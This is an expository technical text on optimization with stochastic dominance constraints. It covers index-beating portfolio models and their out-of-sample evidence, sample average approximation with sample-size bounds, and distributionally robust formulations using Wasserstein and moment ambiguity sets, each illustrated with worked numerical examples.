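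Maximizing the mean under a dominance constraint usually leaves no slack somewhere in the distribution. The investor's best portfolio, w = 1/2, has exactly the same worst payoff as the benchmark, so a slightly optimistic estimate of that payoff is enough to break dominance. Roman, Mitra and Zverovich (2013) instead make the smallest gap between the portfolio and the index as large as possible:

maximize, over portfolios x, the minimum over j of CVaR at level j/S of R(x) − CVaR at level j/S of the index,

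where S is the number of scenarios and j runs from 1 to S. This is the model from the last section that adds the largest possible certain amount to the benchmark, solved with cutting planes. If the smallest gap is negative even at the optimum, no available portfolio dominates the index, and the solution is the one that comes closest by this measure.

Another version compares the sums of the j worst returns, divided by S, without converting them into averages. The literature calls the CVaR version "scaled" and this one "unscaled". They can give different portfolios, as the investor's problem illustrates:

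| Model | Best w | Payoffs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean under the constraint | 1/2 | 1, 2.5, 4 | 2.5 |
| Largest minimum gap, scaled | 1/3 | 1.33, 2.33, 3.33 | 2.33 |
| Largest minimum gap, unscaled | 1/5 | 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 | 2.2 |

The unscaled version is the most cautious because it divides every sum by S, however few returns the sum contains. With 60 scenarios, a gap of 0.01 requires the portfolio's worst return to exceed the index's worst by 0.6, but its mean to exceed the index's mean by only 0.01. The scaled version requires the same margin for the worst return and the mean.

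### Other benchmarks and other rules

Valle, Roman and Mitra (2017) proposed reshaping the benchmark's distribution before requiring the portfolio to dominate it. For example, replacing the investor's benchmark payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 with about 1.42, 1.42 and 3.15 makes the benchmark more skewed. The mean and standard deviation stay the same, but the worst payoff is higher, so the best share falls from 0.5 to 0.29. A portfolio that dominates a reshaped benchmark need not dominate the original index, although the portfolio in this example does. According to Valle, Beasley and Meade (2024), in *Subset second-order stochastic dominance for enhanced indexation*, Cesarone and co-authors compared portfolios and found that those built to dominate skewed benchmarks generally did better on later data.

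Bruni, Cesarone, Scozzari and Tardella start from a much stricter rule, under which the portfolio must beat the index in every scenario. Since this is rarely possible, they limit the total amount by which the portfolio may trail the index across any set of scenarios. Unlike second-order dominance, this rule depends on when the returns occur, so a fund manager whose clients compare the fund with the index every quarter may prefer it. Bonomelli, Cassader and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced optimal tracking error portfolio via quantile regression with SSD constraints*, use a linear program that controls the tail risk of the difference between the portfolio and the index, with a second-order constraint that requires the portfolio's distribution to improve on the index's.

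Cesarone and Puerto replace the single smallest gap with the sum of the k smallest gaps, which gives the scaled model above when k = 1. The sum can be more conservative than the smallest gap, although they describe it as less conservative because it also counts the levels where the portfolio does well. In the investor's problem, the three gaps are 1 − 2w, (1 − w)/2 and w. With k = 2 the best share is still 1/3, but with k = 3 the sum is 1.5 − 1.5w, which is largest at w = 0. The investor would then hold only the safe asset and earn no more than the benchmark on average. This is because a gain in the mean counts only once in the sum, while a loss in the worst payoff also lowers the gaps at the other levels.

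### Results on later data

Hodder, Jackwerth and Kolokolova (2014), in *Improved Portfolio Choice using Second order Stochastic Dominance*, criticize earlier studies for testing portfolios only on the data used to select them. Later studies have used new data, and many report gains. Lakshmanan and colleagues cite Roman, Mitra and Zverovich as finding better risk-adjusted returns. Cesarone and Puerto report that their portfolios outperformed several other dominance-based strategies and the minimum-variance portfolio on data from the FTSE 100, Nasdaq 100 and S&P 500 and on 49 industry portfolios.

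Valle, Beasley and Meade tested the max-min model on S&P 500 stocks, using daily prices from October 2018 to December 2023. At each date, the portfolio could include only stocks then in the index. They chose a portfolio from the latest 60 daily returns, held it for 21 trading days and repeated this 60 times, without transaction costs. They also kept the portfolio's weight in each of 11 sectors within 5% of a fixed sector weight (9.5% to 10.5% for a sector with a fixed weight of 10%). In their own "subset" method, they also aimed for the holdings in each sector to dominate that sector's index.

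| Strategy | Final value of $1 | Growth per year | Volatility | Average number of stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset, scaled | 1.93 | 14.0% | 19.2% | 65 |
| Subset, unscaled | 1.57 | 9.4% | 17.0% | 72 |
| Standard, scaled | 1.86 | 13.3% | 20.4% | 19 |
| Standard, unscaled | 1.39 | 6.8% | 17.3% | 22 |
| S&P 500 | 1.90 | 13.7% | 21.3% | – |

In a study by Valle and colleagues, both standard portfolios ended below the index. The scaled subset portfolio beat the index on all six measures, including the largest fall from a peak and two ratios of return to risk.

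The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The sector weights date from October 2023, almost the end of the test, so an investor in 2019 could not have used them. They also favour the sectors that had grown the most by then. Without the sector limits, the scaled subset portfolio ended at 1.75, well below the index. The advantage with the limits, 0.28 percentage points a year, is small compared with likely trading costs. Valle and colleagues do not report turnover, but if each of the 12 rebalancings a year replaced half of the portfolio, a cost of 0.023% of the value traded would cancel the advantage. They also varied the width of the sector limits from 1% to 20%, and the final value always lay between 1.91 and 1.94, but all twenty runs use the same price history, so they are not independent tests.

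Even the best of these portfolios probably did not dominate the index over the whole period. Second-order dominance requires at least as high a mean return, and the compound growth rate is lower than the mean by about half the variance. Adding that back gives an average return of about 15.0% a year for the scaled subset portfolio and 15.1% for the index. The portfolio ended with more money only because its returns varied less. By the same calculation, the other seven S&P 500 strategies, including the versions without sector limits, also had lower average returns than the index.

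The method did better on Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's 49 industry portfolios. Against an equally weighted average of the industries, two of the four strategies had a higher mean than the benchmark. Against a value-weighted index of US stocks, in which larger companies count for more, three of the four did. At most five of these sixteen strategies can therefore have dominated their benchmark on later data, and a higher mean alone does not establish dominance.

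The in-sample period is probably too short. If the difference between a portfolio's return and the index's has a volatility of 5% a year, its annualized average over 60 days has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. An optimizer choosing among 500 stocks can easily find a portfolio that dominates the index in-sample only by chance. *Testing out-of-sample portfolio performance using second-order stochastic dominance constrained optimization approach* (Xu, 2024) develops stricter criteria to find portfolios whose in-sample dominance is likely to last.

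### Whether plain diversification does as well

In the industry data, much of the gain seems to come from holding many assets in similar amounts. When the benchmark was the value-weighted index, the scaled subset portfolio turned $1 into $2.07, while the index reached $1.73. Equal weights in all 49 industries, with no optimization, gave $2.02, which is about 85% of the subset portfolio's gain over the index and more than the $1.97 from the standard scaled portfolio. A study that compares its dominance portfolio only with a value-weighted index can therefore credit the method with a gain that equal weighting would also have produced. Some published studies use an equally weighted benchmark and others a value-weighted one.

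The S&P 500 results with sector limits support the same explanation. The limits cannot raise the objective that the optimizer maximizes, yet all four strategies had higher growth and better ratios of return to risk with them. Some of this improvement may come from the hindsight in the sector weights, but concentration probably matters too. Without the limits, the standard scaled portfolio held 12 stocks on average and was more volatile than the index it was constrained to dominate.

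Dominance methods still had some advantage in risk. The scaled subset portfolio had a volatility of 20.3%, against 22.3% for its benchmark, the equally weighted average, and its largest fall from a peak was 34.8% instead of 38.3%. An investor who mainly wants to avoid large losses might accept the extra complexity for that, but on this evidence there is little reason to do so for higher returns. The test also ignores the cost of returning the benchmark to equal weights every day.

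### Choosing the distribution of final wealth

The portfolios so far hold their assets for a fixed period. An investor who can trade continuously has many more choices. In a complete market, trading can produce any pattern of final wealth across the possible states of the market, at a price. The pricing kernel ρ gives the price today of one unit of wealth in each state, per unit of probability, and it is high in bad states. The investor's problem is then:

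maximize E[U(X)] subject to E[ρX] ≤ budget and X dominating X₀,

where X is final wealth and X₀ is the benchmark's final wealth.

The cheapest way to obtain any given distribution of wealth is to put the low outcomes in the expensive states. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities*, arrange the benchmark's outcomes in the same way, which reduces the first-order constraint to a minimum level of wealth in each state. This removes the need for the mixed-integer program's binary variables, which mark the states where wealth may fall below each threshold.

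S-shaped utility functions, as in prospect theory, describe people as risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses relative to a reference point. Without a lower limit on wealth, the problem of an investor with such a utility function has no solution, because taking an even larger loss in the most expensive states always funds more gains elsewhere. Earlier work therefore imposed such a limit, called a liquidation boundary. Hu and Liu prove that a first-order stochastic dominance constraint can replace it. The investor then follows the unconstrained rule in good states and receives the benchmark's outcome in bad states.

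If the minimum lies below the reference point, the investor never ends up just above the minimum. In one of their examples, the utility is x^0.6/0.6 for gains and −2√(−x) for losses. In a state where the minimum is −1, the investor ends with either −1 or at least about 0.14, because any sure outcome between those two levels is worse than a gamble between them with the same mean.

Second-order constraints are harder. Wang and Xia (2021) solved the problem for strictly concave utilities. Their investor follows the unconstrained rule but acts as if wealth cost less than ρ in the states where the constraint matters. The proof uses the earlier game against an opponent, who here chooses the weights on ranks, and it needs concavity to swap the order of the two players' moves. This step fails for S-shaped utilities. Hu and Liu instead propose the Poor-Performance-Region Algorithm:

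1. Solve the problem without the dominance constraint.
2. Find the states where this solution gives less wealth than the benchmark, which form the poor performance region.
3. Starting from the worst states, give the investor the benchmark's outcome in the parts of this region where the cumulative constraint would otherwise fail. Elsewhere, use the unconstrained rule with a reduced price.
4. Adjust the multiplier on the budget until the solution spends exactly the available money.

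The algorithm returns a feasible solution that may not be optimal, and it can fail if the price reductions do not increase from good states to bad ones. Hu and Liu tested it on a market with one stock and one bond over 20 years. For a concave power utility, it reproduced Wang and Xia's solution.

Hu and Liu's tests with non-concave utilities are less informative than they seem, because every second-order test in their paper reduces to a concave problem, which Wang and Xia's theorem covers. The benchmarks for the S-shaped utility are log-normal, so they are never negative. Wealth that dominates such a benchmark in the second order can't be negative either, since the average of its worst outcomes would then fall below the benchmark's. Only the part of the utility above zero matters, and that part is a concave power function. The two benchmarks for the other non-concave utility never fall below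 2.3, and that utility is concave above 2. Hu and Liu used five of the log-normal benchmarks with both the power utility and the S-shaped one. The optimum must be the same for both utilities, but for two of the five benchmarks the algorithm gave different answers, so at least one answer in each pair is not optimal.

Hu and Liu also use the algorithm's solution to design a neural network, which has a separate sub-network for each interval of ranks and starts from the algorithm's formulas. On one S-shaped example, this network met the dominance constraint after 10 training steps and the budget after 83, compared with 4,279 and 10,950 for a standard network. It reached an expected utility of 14.75, compared with 12.03 for the standard one. But the algorithm's solution gives about 14.85 with the same parameters, so in this example the new network trained faster than the standard one but did not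 improve on the solution it started from. A real test of either method would need a benchmark that can fall below the reference point, like the one in their first-order example.

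## Constraints estimated from samples

The examples so far take the probabilities as known. In practice the modeller usually has only N draws, from past data or a simulator, and can check the dominance constraint only on those. The standard method, sample average approximation, treats the draws as equally likely scenarios and solves the resulting problem. The solution depends on the draws, so it may violate the true constraint or give up more of the objective than necessary.

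Hu, Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra (2009), in *Sample Average Approximation of Stochastic Dominance Constrained Programs*, analysed this method for second-order constraints. They require

(1/N) · Σᵢ [ max(t − G(z, ξᵢ), 0) − max(t − Yᵢ, 0) ] ≤ ι for every t in [a, b],

where ξᵢ and Yᵢ are the i-th draws and ι is a small slack, the tolerance on every shortfall described earlier. Below, a decision's *excess* means its largest excess in expected shortfall over the benchmark at any threshold.

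### Why sampled solutions violate the constraint

Suppose the investor's benchmark pays 0 with probability 1/6 and 2 otherwise. The portfolio still pays 2 − 2w, 2 + w or 2 + 4w, so its expected shortfall below 2 is 2w/3. The benchmark's is 1/3, so the best share is w = 1/2, and the constraint binds only at threshold 2. To isolate the error in the constraint, assume the investor knows the mean payoff 2 + w and the benchmark's distribution but must estimate the probability of the bad scenario. If a fraction p̂ of the draws are bad, the sampled constraint requires 2wp̂ ≤ 1/3, and the investor picks w = 1/(6p̂), capped at 1.

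With 28 bad draws out of 100, the investor picks w = 0.6, and the true expected shortfall is 0.4 instead of 1/3. In about half of all samples, the bad scenario comes up less often than its true probability implies, and every such sample leads to a violation. As the number of draws N grows, the violations shrink in proportion to 1/√N but become hardly less frequent. As with the S&P 500 portfolios, a wide choice of assets makes the problem worse.

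*On Feasibility of Sample Average Approximation Solutions* (2019) shows that if the constraint does not bind at the true optimum, the proportion of infeasible solutions falls exponentially with N. The investor's original benchmark of 1, 2 and 3 is also safe, because the limit w ≤ 1/2 comes from the worst payoff and applies as soon as the bad scenario appears in the sample.

Sampling can also make the problem impossible to solve. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the outcome is −z² for certain, and the benchmark is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Only z = 0 satisfies the true constraint, since any other decision has a negative mean. If the sample contains more 1s than −1s, the sampled benchmark has a positive mean and no decision satisfies the sampled constraint. This happens in half of all samples with an odd number of draws, however large they are. With a slack of ι = 0.1 and 1,000 draws,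 fewer than 1 sample in 1,000 leaves no permitted decision.

With slack on the sampled constraint, a solution can reliably keep its excess over the original limit to about ι at most, but it can still violate the original constraint. An investor who needs the original constraint to hold must tighten the sampled one instead. In the example with 1,000 draws, lowering the limit at threshold 2 by 0.025 cuts the chance of a violation from about one half to about 5%. The typical share falls to 0.46, which lowers the mean payoff by about 0.04.

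### How many draws are enough

Hu and colleagues prove that the sampled constraint approximates the true one with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability β, a large enough sample ensures with probability at least 1 − β that every decision whose true excess is at most ι − ε passes the sampled constraint, and that every decision that passes has a true excess of at most ι + ε. Setting ι = ε is a natural choice, since every decision that meets the original constraint then passes and no decision with a true excess above 2ε does.

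For an outcome measured by a single number, the following sample size is enough:

N ≥ (12σ²/τ²) · ln[ (1/β) · (3 + ((τ + 4ℓ)D/τ)^d + 2(D′/γ)^(d+2)) ], with γ = (2ε − τ)/(4Γ + 4ℓ + 5τ).

- d is the number of decision variables, and D is the diameter of the set of available decisions.
- D′ is the diameter of the set of combinations of a decision, a threshold and a weight between 0 and 1. The theorem needs the weight for outcomes with several dimensions.
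- ℓ is the average, over scenarios, of the fastest rate at which the outcome changes with the decision.
- Γ is 2 plus the largest mean, over decisions, of the sum |G(z, ξ)| + |Y| + ι.
- σ² is the largest of three variances: that of the rate, that of the sum, and that of the difference in shortfalls.
- τ is a number below 2ε, small enough for an approximation in the proof to hold.

The proof assumes a bounded set of decisions, independent draws, and outcomes that change at a limited rate with the decision. It also assumes that extreme values become exponentially rare, which rules out the power-law tails in many models of stock returns. It does not assume convexity. Hu and colleagues adapted the proof from Wang and Ahmed's result for finitely many constraints on averages in *Sample average approximation of expected value constrained stochastic programs* (2008). Liu and Xu (2010) showed that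 the optimal solutions also converge at an exponential rate.

For the investor whose benchmark is 1, 2 and 3 in the three scenarios, d = 1, D = 1, D′ = √11, ℓ = 7/3 and σ² = 32/3. The table gives the sample size N for 95% confidence, with ι = ε and τ chosen to minimize N. The last column gives the number of draws that keep every sampling error below ε in this small problem, calculated directly with a normal approximation.

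| Tolerance ε | Draws by the formula | Draws by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 480,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.01 | 14 million | 33,000 |

The formula gives a sample size about 400 times larger than needed. One reason is that it uses a variance of 32/3, although the variance of the difference in shortfalls never exceeds 2/3 here. At the resulting 480,000 draws, the standard linear program would have 230 billion shortfall variables, too many to write out.

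The formula is more useful as a guide to what makes a problem hard. The number of draws, N, grows slightly faster than 1/ε², so a tolerance ten times smaller needs more than a hundred times as many draws. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% adds only about 11% to N. The number of decision variables appears as an exponent inside the logarithm, so N grows roughly in proportion to it.

### Stability and the limit theorem

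A sample's distribution differs from the true one, and stability results bound the error from using any distribution close to the true one. Dentcheva and colleagues proved such a result for first-order constraints, measuring closeness by the largest difference in probability over the events that matter for the constraint. For the benchmark, these are the events that it reaches each level t. By a standard inequality, 1,000 draws of the benchmark keep its largest difference below 0.043 with 95% probability.

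If the approximating distributions are close enough to the true ones, the optimal value changes by at most a constant times the distance between them, and every solution of the approximate problem lies near a true solution. The theorem requires the same strict-feasibility condition on the linear approximation that the first-order multipliers needed, and it must hold at every true solution. Part of this condition is that the benchmark has a continuous distribution, so the theorem does not cover the investor's three-valued benchmark. The approximating distributions can still be discrete, as sample distributions are.

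Dentcheva and Römisch (2013), in *Stability and Sensitivity of Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization Models*, proved a similar bound for second- and higher-order dominance in convex problems with a strictly feasible decision. For second order, they measure distance as the optimal-transport distance between the data distributions plus the largest difference between the benchmarks' expected shortfalls. The optimal value again changes by at most a constant times this distance. The solution moves in proportion to the distance in linear problems with finitely many scenarios, but with continuous distributions it may move in proportion to the square root of the distance, so an error of 0.0001 could shift it by about 0.01.

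These bounds involve constants that depend on the unknown true distribution, so they do not give a margin of error. Dentcheva and Römisch's limit theorem does. If the true problem has a unique solution ẑ, the error in the sampled optimal value, multiplied by √N, tends to a normal distribution with mean zero and the variance of

u(G(ẑ, ξ)) − u(Y),

where u is the multiplier of the constraint, which they call a shadow utility. The theorem also assumes that the outcomes and the benchmark are bounded.

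In the example with a benchmark of 0 or 2, the multiplier is u(x) = −1.5·max(2 − x, 0). At w = 1/2 the portfolio's utility is −1.5 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0, so its standard deviation is 0.71. With 1,000 draws and a known benchmark, the sampled optimal value therefore has a standard deviation of 0.022 around the true value of 2.5. Calculating it directly from w = 1/(6p̂) gives the same figure. If the investor also has to estimate the benchmark from 1,000 draws, the standard deviation rises to 0.042. It is better to use a benchmark whose distribution is known, because a rare bad payoff in the benchmark is harder to estimate than a common one in the portfolio.

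The proof holds the multiplier fixed at its true value, although each sample has its own multiplier. In *Stability of optimization problems with stochastic dominance constraints* (2014), Dentcheva and Römisch list estimating these multipliers, which they call shadow utilities, as a remaining extension. They recommend resampling for confidence intervals. The ordinary bootstrap, which redraws N observations from the sample with replacement, works only if the solution is unique. Otherwise they recommend subsampling, which uses smaller samples.

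### Events that the sample misses

The earlier gamble loses 99 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise pays 3. The chance that 1,000 draws contain no loss is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. In those samples the gamble looks like a certain payment of 3, which dominates the benchmark of 1, 2 and 3 in both orders, although the true gamble dominates it in neither. The samples would look the same if the loss were 9,999 or 10 million. Tightening the limits does not help, because on these draws the gamble has no shortfall at any threshold up to 3.

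In most of the remaining 10% of samples, the loss appears once, so its estimated probability is 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. The sampled excess at threshold 1 is then 0.1 instead of the true 0.01. The estimate is correct on average, but hardly any single sample gives a value close to 0.01.

This is consistent with the theorem on sample sizes, because the gamble that can lose 9,999 has a variance of about 10,000, so the formula requires a very large N. But a modeller who estimates the variance from the same 1,000 draws will usually get zero and conclude that the sample is large enough.

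*Sample-Based Consistency in Infinite-Dimensional Conic-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a sample size N for a related problem, in which a constraint has to hold in nearly every scenario. N grows as 1/ε, where ε is the allowed probability that the constraint fails. For a single fixed decision, the formula reduces to ln(1/δ)/ε, where δ is the chance that a failure of probability ε never appears in the sample. An event of probability 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 draws to appear at least once with 95% probability. Estimating its probability with a standard deviation of 20% of the true value takes 250,000 draws.

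With a simulator, the modeller can draw rare scenarios more often than they occur and reduce their weights to compensate, if it is known which scenarios those are. With historical data, the modeller may have to add a severe scenario by hand and guess its probability. Requiring the constraint to hold for every distribution near the sample distribution also gives some protection. A reinforcement learning agent that learns from 1,000 episodes can also miss rare scenarios.

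### Testing a solution on fresh draws

As with the portfolios, a fair test needs new data. Hu and colleagues test a fixed decision in three steps:

1. Draw M new groups of N draws each.
2. In each group, compute the decision's largest excess over all thresholds.
3. Average the M results, add 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence, and accept the decision if the total is at most ι.

The test is somewhat conservative. Taking the largest excess within each group favours thresholds where sampling error inflates the estimate, so the average tends to overstate the true excess. The slack is also necessary here. At low thresholds both shortfalls are zero, so the largest excess is never negative, and with ι = 0 a decision could pass only if it showed no excess in any group.

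For the benchmark of 0 or 2, take ι = 0.05 and 30 groups of 1,000 draws. A share of w = 0.56 has a true excess of 0.04 and typically passes with a total of about 0.045. A share of 0.6, with a true excess of 0.067, typically fails. Since w = 0.56 passes, its mean payoff of 2.56 is a lower bound on the best mean that the relaxed constraint allows. (Hu and colleagues minimize a cost, so in their paper this is the upper bound.)

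To find a good candidate, the method first computes the decision with the smallest possible excess on a sample. If even this decision fails the test, the method increases the sample size. If it passes, the method uses bisection to search for a less cautious decision that still passes. But the 95% confidence applies to a single test, and a search that runs five tests could have up to a 25% chance of accepting a decision it should have rejected. A final test on draws not used in the search would restore the 95% confidence.

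The Lagrangian gives an upper bound, because its maximum is never below the optimal value, whichever multiplier is used. Hu and colleagues take the multiplier from one solved sample, use it to maximize the Lagrangian on each of M new groups, and average the results. If the investor's first sample has 320 bad draws out of 1,000, the multiplier is 1/(2 × 0.32) = 1.56. With 30 new groups, the average plus its margin of error is about 2.61. The two bounds enclose the true optimum of the relaxed problem, which is 2.575. From the bounds, the investor knows that no permitted portfolio could beat w = 0.56 by more than about 0.05. For convex problems with a strictly feasible decision, Hu and colleagues prove that the Lagrangian bound approaches the optimal value as the samples grow, up to the tolerance of their algorithm.

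Testing a fixed decision takes much less computation than optimizing, so the test can use many more draws. The 30 groups together contain 30,000 draws, which gives an event of probability 1 in 10,000 about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A simulator can generate that many draws in moments, but collecting 30,000 daily stock returns would take about 120 years.

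## Constraints that must hold when the probabilities are uncertain

A constraint checked only on a sample cannot limit losses that the sample misses. A robust constraint has to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, which is a collection of distributions that the modeller considers plausible. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2010), in *Robust stochastic dominance and its application to risk-averse optimization*, introduced such constraints for second-order dominance. X robustly dominates Y over a set Q if

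E_P[max(t − X, 0)] ≤ E_P[max(t − Y, 0)] for every threshold t and every distribution P in Q,

where E_P is the mean under P.

The same P applies to both sides, so it now matters in which scenarios the benchmark pays well. Suppose the investor has no idea how likely the three scenarios are, so Q contains every probability distribution over them. Some of these distributions put all the probability on one scenario, so the portfolio must pay at least as much as the benchmark in each scenario. With benchmark payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, this allows w from 1/4 to 1/2. If the benchmark paid 3, 2 and 1 instead, no portfolio would pass, because the portfolio's payoff in the first scenario, 2 − 2w, never reaches 3. The ordinary constraint is the same for both benchmarks when the scenarios are equally likely.

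### Risk aversion and doubt in one multiplier

The largest mean of a random cost V over all P in Q is a coherent measure of risk. At each threshold, the robust constraint applies this measure to the difference between two shortfalls. The utility function constructed earlier from the multiplier is also built from shortfalls, so Dentcheva and Ruszczyński describe their constraints as compositions of measures of risk and utility functions. They derive necessary and sufficient optimality conditions for convex problems, and necessary conditions for smooth nonconvex ones.

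The multiplier then has two parts, a weight on each threshold and a worst-case distribution for that threshold. Suppose the investor knows the benchmark's distribution but believes the bad scenario's probability could be anywhere from 1/3 to 0.4, with the rest split equally between the other two scenarios. The worst-case probability is 0.4 at every threshold. The portfolio's expected shortfall below 2 is then 0.8w, and the benchmark's is 1/3, so the largest permitted share w falls from 0.5 to 0.417. If the investor still maximizes 2 + w, the weight on threshold 2 is 1.25. The multiplier is the utility function −1.25·max(2 − x, 0), with its mean taken under the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

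The resulting penalty in the Lagrangian is 1.25 × 0.8w = w. An investor with no doubts about the probabilities and a multiplier of 1.5 would face the same penalty. One therefore can't tell from the multiplier's effect on the portfolio how much of the caution comes from disliking shortfalls and how much from distrusting the probabilities.

### Moment sets and Wasserstein balls

A moment-based ambiguity set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance, or with values close to them. According to *Distributionally robust second-order stochastic dominance constrained optimization with Wasserstein distance* (Mei, Liu and Chen, 2021), Guo, Xu and Zhang (2017) replaced such a set with a discrete approximation and solved the resulting dominance problem approximately. The mean and variance are easier to estimate than a whole distribution, but many distributions share them, so the set never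 shrinks to the true distribution, however much data the modeller collects.

A Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution that can be reached from the data by moving probability an average distance of at most r. The radius can shrink as data accumulate. Peng and Delage (2024) use such a ball in *Data-Driven Optimization with Distributionally Robust Second Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints* and find that their solutions approach the true ones as the number of independent samples grows.

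*Distributionally robust portfolio optimization with second-order stochastic dominance based on wasserstein metric* combines the two kinds of set by restricting both the distance and the moments, and maximizes the worst-case expected return under a robust dominance constraint.

### Why a fixed benchmark can rule out every risky decision

Moving an outcome down by one unit raises its shortfall below any threshold by at most one unit. The expected shortfall therefore changes by at most the average distance moved, a fact Dentcheva and Yi use in one of their proofs. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, a ball of radius r around the outcome's distribution contains distributions whose expected shortfall is higher by an amount as close to r as one likes. Suppose an outcome is 2 for certain and r = 0.01. Moving a probability of 1 in 10,000 down by 100 uses up the whole radius. The outcome is then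 −98 with that probability, and the expected shortfall below 1 rises from 0 to 0.0099. Moving a probability of 1 in a million down by 10,000 instead raises it to 0.009999.

The worst-case shortfall thus exceeds the shortfall on the data by r at every threshold, including those where the benchmark has no shortfall. If the benchmark is fixed and always returns at least 1, no decision exposed to this uncertainty satisfies the constraint at threshold 1.

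A constraint on the mean is less fragile than a dominance constraint. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Expected Value Constraints* (Fonseca and Junca, 2021) derives conditions on the radius of the Wasserstein ball and the required mean under which a feasible decision exists. Roughly, some decision's sample mean must exceed the required mean by the most that its mean can fall within the ball. A dominance constraint allows no such margin at the benchmark's lowest payoff, because it requires an expected shortfall of zero there and no decision can have a smaller one.

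The safe asset's payoff is certain, so the ball here covers only the risky asset's payoff, which is 0, 3 or 6 in the data. Moving that payoff by r moves the portfolio's payoff by wr, so the worst-case shortfall is wr higher than the shortfall in the data. The table gives the largest permitted share for r = 0.05 and the fixed benchmark of 1, 2 and 3, under different assumptions about the risky payoff and the thresholds.

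| Risky payoff | Thresholds | Largest w | Mean on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known distribution | All | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Can take any value | All | 0 | 2.00 |
| Can take any value | From 1.01 | 0.07 | 2.07 |
| Can take any value | From 1.5 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| Never below −10 | All | 0.08 | 2.08 |
| Never below 0 | All | 0.48 | 2.48 |

Restricting the thresholds makes risky choices feasible again, but the result depends heavily on the lowest threshold. Assuming a lowest possible payoff also makes them feasible, and the assumed value then matters more than the radius. If the risky asset can pay −10, the ball contains distributions that give this payoff a small probability, however small r is. The portfolio then pays 2 − 12w, which must be at least 1, so w cannot exceed 1/12 for any positive radius. Collecting more data near the middle of the distribution does little to help an investor who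 is unsure whether the worst payoff is 0 or −10.

Moment sets run into the same difficulty. For an outcome with mean m and standard deviation s, a classical formula of Herbert Scarf gives the worst-case expected shortfall below t:

½ · ( √(s² + (m − t)²) − (m − t) ).

This is positive at every threshold unless s is zero, so again only the safe asset satisfies the constraint. If the constraint applies only at thresholds of 1.5 and above, an investor who knows only the portfolio's mean and variance can hold at most a third in the risky asset. Mao, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization*, take the worst case in the dominance order itself, which gives a single pessimistic distribution. For a known mean and variance, the second-order worst case is the distribution whose expected shortfalls are those in Scarf's formula. Its left tail is unbounded,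 so it cannot dominate a benchmark that has a lowest payoff.

The type of transport distance also matters, as *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) points out for robust models in general. The ball above limits the average move. Limiting the root-mean-square move instead penalizes distant losses more heavily, and the extra shortfall at a threshold d below the portfolio's worst payoff falls to (wr)²/(4d), which is much smaller but still positive. If the ball limits the largest move to 0.05, the investor can hold w = 0.488 with no assumption about the lowest payoff, but that ball excludes the rare disasters that motivated the robust constraint.

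### A benchmark that moves with the data

Mei and colleagues ensure that the problem has a feasible solution by making the benchmark a portfolio of the same assets. If z is the vector of portfolio weights, z₀ the benchmark's weights and ξ the vector of returns, both zᵀξ and z₀ᵀξ change when the distribution of ξ changes. The benchmark is then always feasible, since it dominates itself under every distribution. They also assume that the benchmark's possible returns lie in a bounded interval, and they check the dominance constraint only at thresholds in that interval.

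A moving benchmark always satisfies its own constraint, but it may be the only decision that does. This happens when asset returns can take any value and the constraint covers all thresholds. For every fully invested portfolio other than the benchmark, an opponent can then move a little probability to a distant scenario where that portfolio loses heavily and the benchmark loses nothing.

More portfolios qualify when returns are bounded, but even a tiny radius has a large effect. Let b be the benchmark's worst return in the data. At threshold b, neither the chosen portfolio nor the benchmark has any shortfall in the data, so nothing offsets the shortfall added when an opponent gives some other possible scenario a small probability. The chosen portfolio must therefore return at least as much as the benchmark in every possible scenario where it returns less than b. How strict this requirement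 is depends on which scenarios count as possible.

In their 2020 preprint, Peng and Delage also studied the case where the decision and the benchmark rely on different sources of information. This case better fits an investor with a fixed benchmark, who then needs bounded outcomes or restricted thresholds.

### Solving the robust problem

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, but a duality formula removes them from the problem. For a function h of the data and N observations ξ̂ᵢ,

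max over P in the ball of E_P[h(ξ)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/N) · Σᵢ max over ξ of ( h(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ̂ᵢ‖ ) }.

Here λ is a penalty per unit of distance. An opponent moves each observation to wherever the increase in h minus this penalty is largest. For the investor, h is the portfolio's shortfall below a threshold, which rises by at most w for each unit that the risky payoff falls. If λ is below w, the opponent can gain without limit by moving observations further down. At λ = w, moving them brings no net gain, and the formula gives the shortfall on the data plus wr, as before.

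Mei and colleagues apply this formula at each threshold to the difference between the two portfolios' shortfalls. They then bound the optimum on both sides with an optimistic problem and a cautious one.

The optimistic problem considers only a finite list of possible scenarios and thresholds. This drops some constraints, so its best return is at least the true optimum. The problem is a linear program, but with 22 observations, 120 scenarios and 120 thresholds it has about 331,000 constraints, so the paper also gives a cutting-plane method.

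The cautious problem splits the range of thresholds into K intervals. In the true constraint, the opponent must fix one threshold for all scenarios, but here the opponent may pick a different threshold in each scenario, within the same interval. Any portfolio that satisfies this stricter constraint also satisfies the true one. With K = 1, the opponent can always use the benchmark's own return as the threshold, so the portfolio must at least match the benchmark in every possible scenario. More intervals weaken the opponent, and the error in the constraint is at most 2/K times the width of the threshold range. The cautious problem isn't convex. Mei and colleagues alternate between optimizing the portfolio and optimizing the auxiliary variables, which improves the return at each round but may not reach the best possible return.

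The proofs that both bounds converge to the true optimum rely on conditions that the paper's own problem cannot meet. The first proof needs strict feasibility, which fails at the benchmark's lowest possible return, as it does without robustness. The largest violation is therefore never below zero, so every feasible portfolio already minimizes it, which contradicts the second proof's assumption that some direction reduces it further. To meet these conditions, the thresholds would have to start higher, at a level that the benchmark falls below with positive probability under every distribution in the ball. The bounds remain valid because they follow from dropping and adding constraints.

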